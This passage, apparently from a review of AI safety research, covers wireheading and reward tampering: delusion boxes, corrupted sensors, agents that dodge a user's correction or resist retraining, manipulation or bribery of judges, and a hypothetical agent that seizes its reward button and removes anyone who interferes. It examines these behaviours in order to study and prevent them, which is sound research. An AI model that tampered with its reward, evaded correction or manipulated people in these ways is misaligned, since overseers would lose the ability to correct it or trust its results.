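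If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, all its later policies will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. The agent may still change its program, for example to one that would behave badly in situations that never arise, but such a change does no harm. This result is stronger than Hibbard's, which shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, which could still choose a harmful change without his rule about strict improvement.

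The theorem doesn't cover the delusion box. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its utility function might still alter the observations that the function takes as input. A reward-maximising agent with a realistic value function would keep its goal of maximising reward and use the box to achieve it. To prevent the agent from both changing its utility function and tampering with its observations, the designer needs a realistic value function and a utility function about the world.

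A realistic agent also protects a utility function that its designers got wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on reward tampering with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks, but a user will correct this if the agent walks past. An agent that judges the future by its present function, and foresees how the correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores this effect has no reason to avoid the user, and goes on to gather diamonds as intended. The same indifference makes ignorant agents liable to damage themselves, but here it allows the user to correct the function. The designers have to decide whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to be able to correct it.

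### Finding the target in a learned model

Everitt and Hutter consider the main drawback of utility agents to be that someone must specify the utility function by hand. A designer can define checkmate, but would have great difficulty defining a goal such as making humans happy. The utility function must also take as input the agent's own representation of the world, which may be as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural network. Rewards avoid both difficulties, since a judge only has to recognise a good result when it happens. Heinisch calls writing a utility function a strictly harder problem than giving rewards, because any reward scheme is also a utility function that returns the latest reward.

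Hibbard suggests that designers could supply descriptions, images or recordings, which the agent would match to structures in its model. For example, a utility function might be 1 when a certain John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

The model learned by the chess agent with the text interface could include a position in the chess program's memory, the text that reports this position, and perhaps a wooden board on which someone copies the moves. "The position in the game" describes all of them reasonably well. If the agent took this description to mean the text, it would be valuing its observations again, even though its utility function was formally about the modelled world. The method therefore prevents self-delusion only if the description picks out the right part of the model.

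Hibbard replies that other methods need knowledge of the environment too, since a reward signal that accurately guides an agent already contains a lot of it. This is true, but the judge can supply that knowledge one game at a time, after seeing the results, whereas whoever writes a utility function has to supply it in advance.

The model also has to represent the target. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations favours tracking the state of the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that state. In one of their grids, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens and later clear them off. To predict what the agent would see after clearing the lens, the model has to store the locations of the real diamonds. If the agent could never clear the lens, the model could predict well without storing those locations.

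### When the model changes

An agent that keeps learning will revise its model, and the utility function may then evaluate it incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the chess agent's utility function treats the first number as the chance that the agent has won, switching from one model to the other would make the agent try to lose, even though nothing in the world had changed.

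An agent that foresees such a reversal has a reason to prevent it. It could preserve its old model, which might mean resisting further training, or it could make sure its utility function changes along with the model. An agent that ignores how changes to its model would affect its later actions has no reason to do either, but its designers then have to keep its utility function consistent with its model.

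Swapping two numbers is an easy case because an exact translation exists. But a new model might divide up the world differently. Suppose an early model has one variable for John Smith's health, and a later one has thousands of variables for his organs and tissues but none for his health as a whole. The later model is more accurate, but the designer's description no longer has an obvious match in it. Hibbard expects an agent's matches to change as it learns, and says an agent that can't find a match may fail or keep looking. He doesn't say how it should choose between several imperfect matches.

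### Errors that work like a delusion box

A model-based agent can also go wrong if it mistakes a fake for the real thing. Suppose the chess agent can play honestly, with a probability $p$ of winning, or show itself a recording of a won game. Its model wrongly gives a probability $\varepsilon$ that playing the recording would make it win the real game. The agent plays the recording if

$$\varepsilon > p$$

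When $p = 0.4$, only a large error would mislead the model-based agent, but when its opponent is so strong that $p = 0.001$, an error of 0.2% is enough. The goal-seeking agent also had a stronger incentive to cheat when its task was harder, but it understood exactly what it was doing. The model-based agent cheats only because it is mistaken, so it would stop if it learned the truth.

Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may get shot while trying to dry their hair. Wireheading is therefore only one of the failures that an inaccurate model can cause, but some errors are more likely than others to affect what an agent does. A planner compares many possible actions and takes the one with the highest estimated utility, so it tends to choose actions it overrates and avoid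 those it underrates. If its model wrongly predicts certain success for just one plan in a thousand, the agent will choose that plan whenever no other looks as good.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the function that reads the model. If this function misinterprets some of the agent's beliefs, the agent may seek out situations that produce those beliefs. They find it encouraging that an agent with no motive to tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs, so designers could in principle learn to interpret those beliefs. This would help designers find such errors, but they would still have to look for them before the agent exploited them.

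### AIXI with other utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function on histories, and its observations need not include a reward. They developed it partly because AI alignment may require a utility function that users can specify.

Some of AIXI's mathematical properties still hold after this change. If a computer can approximate the utility function from below, and a history that ends early has the utility of its worst possible continuation, then a computer can also approximate the highest achievable value from below. Wyeth and Hutter caution that this result doesn't directly improve on existing approximations of AIXI.

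Their utility functions apply to histories, not states of the world, so some invite self-delusion and others prevent it. "The latest reward" and "the observations show a checkmate" both invite it. A history also contains the agent's actions, so in Ring and Orseau's model the designer could withhold credit for a checkmate if the agent had changed the box's program. This works because the model labels that part of the action as $d_t$. A real robot has no such label on the movements that would cover its camera.

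Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function on histories can in principle avoid input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The function could reward the agent only for following that policy exactly. But a designer who could write this function would already know what the agent should do at every step, and could program it to do that directly.

Hibbard's method is also hard to combine with AIXI, because AIXI never settles on one model, and each program in its mixture has its own internal states. One program might represent the chessboard as 64 squares, another as a list of moves and a third as a cloud of particles. A utility function about the board would have to identify checkmate in each of them. Hibbard's agent has to identify it in only one, because it uses only the most probable program, but its decisions don't allow for the possibility that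 this program is wrong.

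## Learning the objective from reward without a motive to tamper

Designers often find it easier to supply rewards than a utility function. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this advantage in a design they call value reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward signal, but it treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which it tries to maximise.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

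In their model the agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state of the world $s$. The judge has a utility function $u^*$ and issues the inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the self-delusion function, which describes what happens to the reward on its way to the agent. It is the identity function if the sensor works normally. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1. Ring and Orseau's box is a labelled part of the agent's action, whereas here the alteration is just one more fact about the state of the world.

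The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts events: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of then observing the reward $r$. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the judge's utility function. When the agent observes $r$ in state $s$, it drops every candidate that gives $s$ some other utility and rescales the rest, which gives $C(u\mid s,r)$. Let $\bar u(s,r)$ be the average utility that the remaining candidates give $s$, weighted by these probabilities. The value of an action is the utility the agent expects to assign to the result once it has seen the reward:

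$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r)$$

This naive learner behaves exactly like a reward-maximising agent. Every candidate consistent with the observation has $u(s) = r$, so $\bar u(s,r)$ equals $r$, and $V(a)$ is the expected observed reward.

Everitt and Hutter give a chess example in which the agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the judge has ordinary tastes and values a loss at −1, and a 1/3 chance that the judge wants it to lose and values a loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will become certain that the judge wanted it to lose, so it values this plan at 1. It therefore prefers losing to the neutral position, even though it initially thought the judge probably didn't want it to lose.

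### Comparing two predictions

The agent's two sets of beliefs disagree about a tampered sensor, and Everitt and Hutter use the disagreement as a constraint. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(s\mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

where $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that give $s$ the utility $r$. In words, the reward the agent predicts in each possible resulting state must match what its beliefs about utility imply.

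Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the chess agent has no idea which positions the judge likes.

| Reward | Implied by beliefs about utility | Predicted with a working sensor | Predicted with the sensor fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Rigging the sensor makes a reward of 1 certain, but the agent's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to do it. Because the agent only has to compare these two probabilities, the designer doesn't need to list the ways of tampering or locate the sensor's state in the agent's model of the world.

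The no-wireheading theorem says that for every permitted action

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

For the proof, let $C(r\mid s,u)$ be 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, observing $r$ multiplies the probability of $u$ by $C(r\mid s,u)/C(r\mid s)$, and under the constraint $B(r\mid s)$ can replace the denominator. Averaged over the rewards the agent might observe, the new probability of $u$ therefore equals the old one:

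$$C(u)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\cdot\frac{C(r\mid s,u)}{B(r\mid s)} = C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u) = C(u)$$

Substituting this into the definition of $V(a)$ gives the theorem. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent chooses between permitted actions as if its utility function were fixed as the average of the candidates. In the example with the two possible judges, the agent values an honest loss at $\tfrac23\cdot(-1)+\tfrac13\cdot 1 = -\tfrac13$ and the neutral position at 0, so it no longer tries to lose.

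The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change one's belief about whether there is any, but merely deciding to look should not. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while opening the fridge.

The theorem removes the motive to tamper, but the test still allows some tampering. In the neutral position, where both possible judges would give 0, the agent is allowed to fix its sensor at 0. Everitt and Hutter expect that an agent with no motive would rarely do this, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

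They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings: normal, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward (−3) and stuck at the highest (3). The reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most parameter settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with a normal sensor. This confirms the calculation works as intended, but the simulation is weak evidence about harder environments because the agent could simply pick its state.

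### The prior over utility functions

The design depends on $B$ and $C$ agreeing whenever the sensor works normally. If they disagree, the constraint may forbid honest actions or permit tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify a prior $C(u)$ that guarantees this agreement.

A designer could start from $C$ and work out $B$, but this requires a description of how every state of the world distorts the reward. With that description, the designer could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward, without needing the constraint. Everitt and Hutter consider it more feasible to start from $B$. The designer finds a few states in which the sensor certainly works, reads off the agent's predicted rewards there, and solves a set of linear equations for the probabilities of the utility functions. The simulation had ten candidate functions and seven possible rewards, and two well-chosen states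 were enough. Nobody has a short list of candidate functions for human preferences that is sure to include the right one.

The choice of candidates also matters because one possible utility function is "whatever the sensor shows", which fits every observed reward, with or without tampering. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent might tamper if it took this function seriously, but suggest that the function's prior probability may be low enough to prevent this. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would take a similar idea, their proximal hypothesis, seriously.

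The existence of reliable states is an assumption about where corruption can occur, and without it no agent could learn the objective from reward. The theorem also covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions for later work.

### Finding the motive in a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (revised 2021), Everitt and colleagues ask more generally which designs give an agent a motive to tamper. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may get around most defences. By contrast, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* calls for architectures in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals.

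Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a network of arrows showing what affects what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a quantity it maximises. Such a path doesn't guarantee a motive, since the effect along it might be zero.

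For a reward-maximising agent whose reward function can change, the diagram contains two paths from the action $A_1$ to the next reward $R_2$:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

$S_2$ is the next state of the world and $\Theta_2$ is the reward function in force at that time. The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path through $S_2$, for example by winning at chess. Earning reward along the path through $\Theta_2$ is reward function tampering. Input tampering, which includes the delusion box, takes a third path, through the relationship between the world and the reward function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its satellite receiver to appear to have arrived.

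### Protecting the reward function

To remove the motive for reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues recommend current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. At step $k$, a standard agent and a current-reward-function agent maximise

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

respectively. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force then, so it gains by installing a generous one. The other agent scores every future state with the function in force now, which its next action comes too late to change.

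Whether such an agent also protects its present function depends, as with the realistic and ignorant agents of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, on whether it foresees how a change would affect its later actions. An agent that ignores this effect has no motive either to protect the function or to change it, provided that two assumptions hold:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.
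- The score for a state depends only on the state, not on which reward function is installed at the time.

If the agent does foresee how altering the reward function would affect its later actions, we must also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from its user's reaction. Under all three assumptions, its only possible motive is to preserve the function.

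In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report a test in a grid where the agent can push around words that define its reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks, so the most rewarding strategy is to change the rule and collect rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this, while the current-reward-function agent left the rule alone. The standard agent collected more reward but far fewer diamonds. The current-reward-function method requires "query access", meaning the agent must be able to find out how its current reward function would score a state it has not reached.

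Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn the intended reward function. In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. If the evidence is private and gives the agent information only about the intended reward, the agent's only possible motive for influencing the evidence is to make it more informative. That is often welcome, but it could lead the agent to interrogate its user by force. The designer must also specify how the evidence depends on the user's intentions, because the agent never observes those intentions and so cannot learn the relationship from data.

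### Protecting the inputs

A current-reward-function agent could still use a delusion box, because an unaltered reward function can receive false inputs. Everitt and colleagues' main answer is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. This is Hibbard's model-based approach, and it works only if those beliefs represent the task and the reward function evaluates them correctly.

The chess agent could combine the two remedies by scoring its beliefs about the board with its present reward function and planning as if neither that function nor its predictive model would change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the agent would then gain nothing from either kind of tampering.

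### When the agent can change the judge

Persuasion is a harder case for both proposals, because the judge is the source of the reward and also part of the world the agent is supposed to affect. For example, the chess agent might bribe the judge to award a 1 whatever the result. Everitt and Hutter's model excludes this case by assuming that the inner reward always equals the true utility. Their constraint could still rule out the bribe, because it compares only probabilities, and the bribe makes a reward of 1 certain, just as a tampered sensor does.

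The constraint could fail to prevent flattery if the judge was already being flattered in the states the designer treated as reliable. The agent would then learn its beliefs about utility from a flattered judge, so its two predictions would agree. And if the agent changes what the judge wants, there is no longer a single $u^*$ for it to learn.

A current-reward-function agent avoids part of the problem. If the judge's present standards define its reward function, it gains nothing by persuading the judge to score draws as wins, because it still values draws by those standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that this is not enough. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would want more if he became a believer. If the system adds up Bob's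 satisfaction at each moment, converting him loses it 100 on the first step and gains it 100 on every later one, which raises its total over more than two steps.

A system that always uses Bob's initial preferences has no reason to convert him. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Such a system may also change people as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

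Hibbard faced the same choice in his 2015 paper on corrupted reward sources. His agent uses its model of the world to simulate people, who assign values to a history. If the agent always uses people's latest values, it can keep up as humanity changes, but it gains by making people easier to please. If it instead judges all its actions by people's values at one date, which its program moves forward from time to time, it has a motive to delete the code that moves the date.

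He chose the latest values and added a penalty based on his comparison of people's standards before and after an action. Let $\delta_n$ be the rise in a history's value when people judge it by their standards at a later step $n$ instead of their earlier ones. The action gets a value of 0 if it breaks whichever of three conditions the designer has chosen:

1. No $\delta_n$ is positive.
2. The average of the $\delta_n$ is not positive.
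3. The $\delta_n$ show no upward trend, which Hibbard measures by multiplying each by the number of steps since the action and adding up the results.

The conditions can give different results. Suppose the chess agent talks to the judge, and the judge's standards then change over three steps in one of the following ways.

| Effect on the judge | $\delta$ at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
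|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient at first, then strict | 0.2, −0.1, −0.2 | Broken | Met | Met |
| Strict at first, then lenient | −0.3, 0, 0.2 | Broken | Met | Broken |

Condition 2 lets the agent offset a lenient period with a strict one, so a patient agent might end up with a judge who is permanently easier to please while the average catches up. Condition 1 prevents this, but it would also penalise a good teacher.

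Hibbard's penalty applies to past actions, and the agent has to infer from them which future actions would also get 0, so it might fail to recognise a new form of manipulation. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the method would work, and suggested that designers might have to settle for an estimated probability that it would.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, look for a learning process that the agent cannot manipulate. They call a process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so the agent can discover it but not choose it. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that the agent's actions do not change the reward function it expects to learn on average.

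A chess example shows why the weaker property is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black, and its reward function normally favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this rule, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of learning that White should win. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

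Everitt and Hutter leave open whether their constraint could hold on average over the possible resulting states, instead of in each one. The coin example is a reason for caution, because the agent reverses the purpose of the game even though the expected belief stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward function on what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. They compare this to an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the instruction itself. But if it must follow what the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by changing the contents.

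They tested this in a grid where a simulated child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 if banking is right, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is right. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The harmless policy is to ask the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
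|---|---|---|---|
| Mother: banker, father: doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer, and takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both: doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner can predict the answer. It avoids asking because it gives the banker's reward function a weight of one half until it hears the answer.

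The counterfactual learner has no such motive, but it may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would therefore have to get much of the learning process right in advance, which is difficult for the same reasons that writing a utility function is difficult.

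Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI system that can change people's preferences. Some were based on people's initial preferences, their latest preferences, or the "natural" preferences they would have had without the system. Each objective either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The strictest allows only behaviour that no version of the person would consider worse than inaction, which in Bob's case rules out every action. Deciding which changes to a person are legitimate takes moral judgement as well as technical work, whereas removing the motive to tamper with a sensor is a technical problem.

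### Attempts to build such agents

Few experiments have tested these designs so far, and value reinforcement learning itself seems not to have gone beyond the 2016 simulation. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) is the closest recent test. It applies current-reward-function optimisation to the choice of which experiences an agent learns from. When the agent has a surprising experience, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both by the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

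In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults in their rewards. One gridworld contains a version of the delusion box, a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The method worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. Keeping the current reward function does not by itself protect its inputs, as the causal analysis predicts.

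The method also needs some initial experience free of reward hacking, and without it the agent did no better than an ordinary one. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after this initial training worked as well as training on the true reward, so only the other two tasks show a clear benefit from comparing copies.

Assistance games extend the work on direct learning. In these games, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they want. A simulated person working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. Together, the simulated person and the assistant completed about 80%, and the person needed only 158 actions. Real participants also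 needed fewer actions with the assistant's help.

In principle the assistant has no incentive to deceive, because its success depends on the real goal and not on the person's feedback. But these results measure helpfulness, not resistance to tampering, and Laidlaw and colleagues stress that the approach needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games of this kind. When the human also follows an algorithm, the pair is guaranteed to approach about 63% of the best achievable result. The paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

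Even a design that leaves an ideal agent little reason to tamper may not protect a trained one. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving three simulated needs, and some had an extra action that reset the needs directly, which is a form of input tampering. Relieving needs could never earn more than 0.75 per attempt, and solving the task earned more in every layout Metoyer checked. An ideal agent would therefore reset its needs once or twice and still reach the goal.

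The trained agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. The agents with the reset action kept behaving almost at random, so they had failed to learn rather than found a better strategy. They learned the task in every run where Metoyer penalised each reset by 0.1.

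## Whether trained systems come to aim at their reward

Ring and Orseau's agent uses the box because it is defined to maximise reward, but a trained system has no such definition. Its developers start with a neural network, reward some of its behaviour, and keep whatever network results. That network might aim at its reward, at the intended task, or at something else that coincided with both during training. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

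### Turner's argument

The objection that a trained agent need not want reward comes from a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. It concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. In the simplest of these, called REINFORCE, taking the action $a$ after the history $h$ changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

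Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability the network gave to the action, $r$ is the reward that followed, $b$ is a baseline such as the recent average reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. An action followed by a reward above the baseline becomes more likely in similar situations. The reward only scales the change, and nothing in the formula requires the network to predict reward or even represent it.

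Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens computations about them. The agent may later work out that the button drives its training. But it has never been rewarded for seizing the button, so nothing has made it inclined to do so.

The same point can be shown with numbers for the delusion box, chosen here to illustrate the formula and not taken from Turner. Suppose a network can play honest chess for a reward of 0.4 or use the box for a reward of 1, and that it starts out using the box once in a million steps. It has one adjustable score for each option and chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Let $b = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Honest play earns exactly the baseline, so it leaves the scores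 unchanged. Each use of the box multiplies the odds of using it again by about 1.13. On average the network would need about nine million steps to start using the box regularly, and a training run of 100,000 steps would have a 90% chance of ending before the network had tried the box at all. AIXI, by contrast, could start using the box as soon as it read about it in a manual.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the behaviour with the highest reward, which would include using the box. Turner replies that these proofs assume a learner that keeps trying everything, and that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

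Turner also argues that a capable agent may avoid the reward button on purpose. An agent that already cares about putting rubbish in bins can predict that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. He thinks this is why most people do not wirehead. The agent reasons like the realistic agent of Everitt, Filan and colleagues. This protection works only once the agent can foresee how pressing the button would change it, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of its reach until then.

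Turner points out that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as for reward itself, so it need not produce systems that want reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doubts that real trained systems become like AIXI as they improve.

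### Systems that plan with a learned model

Some systems don't rely on policy-gradient training. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns a model that predicts future rewards and then searches for the actions with the highest predicted rewards. Such a system looks much more like Ring and Orseau's agent, because it could predict what the box would do and use it without first having tried it by chance.

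Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even a planner need not aim at its reward. The planner cannot apply the true reward function to a future that has not happened, so it relies on learned estimates of how good each outcome would be, which Byrnes treats as its desires. A separate process corrects these estimates by comparing them with the rewards that arrive. Because this process works without any understanding of the world, it follows crude rules, such as crediting an unexpected reward to whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The system as a whole is built to maximise reward, but the planner pursues the outcomes it currently estimates to be best.

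If the planner is thinking about the reward signal when credit is assigned, it can come to want the signal itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, a desire for reward and nothing else. He expects the weak drive, because other things also get credit, such as food and friendship in people.

Two features of learning make even the weak drive less likely. First, credit tends to go to events just before the reward, and the signal arrives too late to fit that pattern well. Second, once one idea predicts a reward accurately, the reward is no longer a surprise, so other ideas that predict it equally well get no credit. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". For example, a child learns that sweets are good, and learning years later that sweets cause certain signals in the brain does not make the adult crave those signals.

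Animal-learning psychologists call this blocking, and a standard model of it shows how much the order of events can matter. In the model, each cue has a weight, and the predicted reward $V$ is the sum of the weights of the cues present. After a reward $r$, each of those weights changes by $\alpha(r-V)$. Suppose the chess agent receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins 40% of its games. It can notice two cues, "I have won" and "my reward register shows 1".

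| What the agent knows when training starts | Weight of winning | Weight of the register | Value of an honest game | Value of overwriting the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what winning is | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| What winning is and what the register is | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two agents received the same rewards for the same games, but the first would play on and the second would tamper, because the second already had a concept of the register when credit was assigned. The first agent's restraint is also fragile. If it overwrote its register for some other reason and received a reward of 1, the register's weight would rise. With $\alpha = 0.1$, five such accidents in a row would raise the weight above 0.4.

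Language models resemble the second agent, because they read about reward, training and AI systems long before any reinforcement learning begins. By 2025 Turner had accepted this. He wrote that he had not appreciated in 2022 how much a language model knows when its reinforcement learning starts, and that it might therefore already have thoughts about reward that the training could strengthen. He also worried that models might learn from human writing that clever AIs pursue reward, and then imitate them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

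A planner that doesn't want reward might still interfere with it. Byrnes expects such a planner to sabotage the process that edits its desires, because most aims are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. Such sabotage would count as reward tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, though not as wireheading.

In a later post, *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers developers who deliberately make a planning agent want a person to press a button. He thinks a few presses would be enough to create that desire, just as one delicious meal can make someone plan a return to the restaurant. The agent would need to understand the world already, see each press just before the reward arrives, and have no stronger source of reward. It would work hard for anyone who credibly promised a press. Once it could, it would probably seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere.

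This agent wants the button pressed, which is not quite the same as wanting reward. In the terms of Cohen and colleagues' magic box, it aims at one step between the world and the reward. This gives its developers little protection, because a button press is still not the task. Byrnes expects that if they hid the button, the credit would go to an earlier event, such as sending a good email. He does not think that would make the agent safe either.

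A reader of the post doubted that the craving would last, since many human addicts want to stop wanting their drug. Byrnes answered that addicts have other drives that compete with the drug, whereas the developers he imagined would first remove any competing drives. His answer suggests that ordinary training would rarely produce such a single-minded agent, because it rewards many things.

### Whether training favours reward-seekers

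Even if a system could learn any of several aims, it may be more likely to learn some than others. According to Redwood Research, reinforcement learning strengthens any pattern in the network that leads to high reward, including motivations. A reward-seeking motivation favours whatever actions the system believes will earn high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the aim is simple and needs no extra reasoning. An AI that wanted paperclips would first have to work out that earning reward now would help it make paperclips later. But a family of related aims shares these advantages, so they do not favour reward over the others.

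Turner's red object is still a problem for this argument. If the judge rewards exactly the behaviour the designer wants, an agent that aims to play chess well and an agent that aims for a good verdict from the judge earn the same reward, so training favours neither. The tie breaks when the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly scores one position in twenty, for example, an agent that studies the judge can collect extra points that an agent aiming only to play chess well will miss.

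*Physics of RL*, a post from 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to look for another way to break the tie. In each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about how its grader works or relies on a local skill that suits the task. Each approach improves with practice, and part of the improvement carries over to other tasks. With a single task, reward-seeking prevails if it starts out sufficiently better than the local skill, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. The model predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because practice at working out what a grader rewards can help on every task, while practice at a local skill may not help on others. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to prevail, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when initial rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic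 scales.

Nobody has tested these dynamics on a real training run, and the post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task through local skill does not help the system reason about the grader. One reader objected that the model ignores the extra effort that reasoning about the grader takes. If a system needs the local skill anyway, it may gain nothing by thinking about the grader as well. The post also uses "reward-seeking" for any reasoning about the grading process that guides what the system does, so a reward-seeking system might do exactly what its developers intended as long as the grader was accurate.

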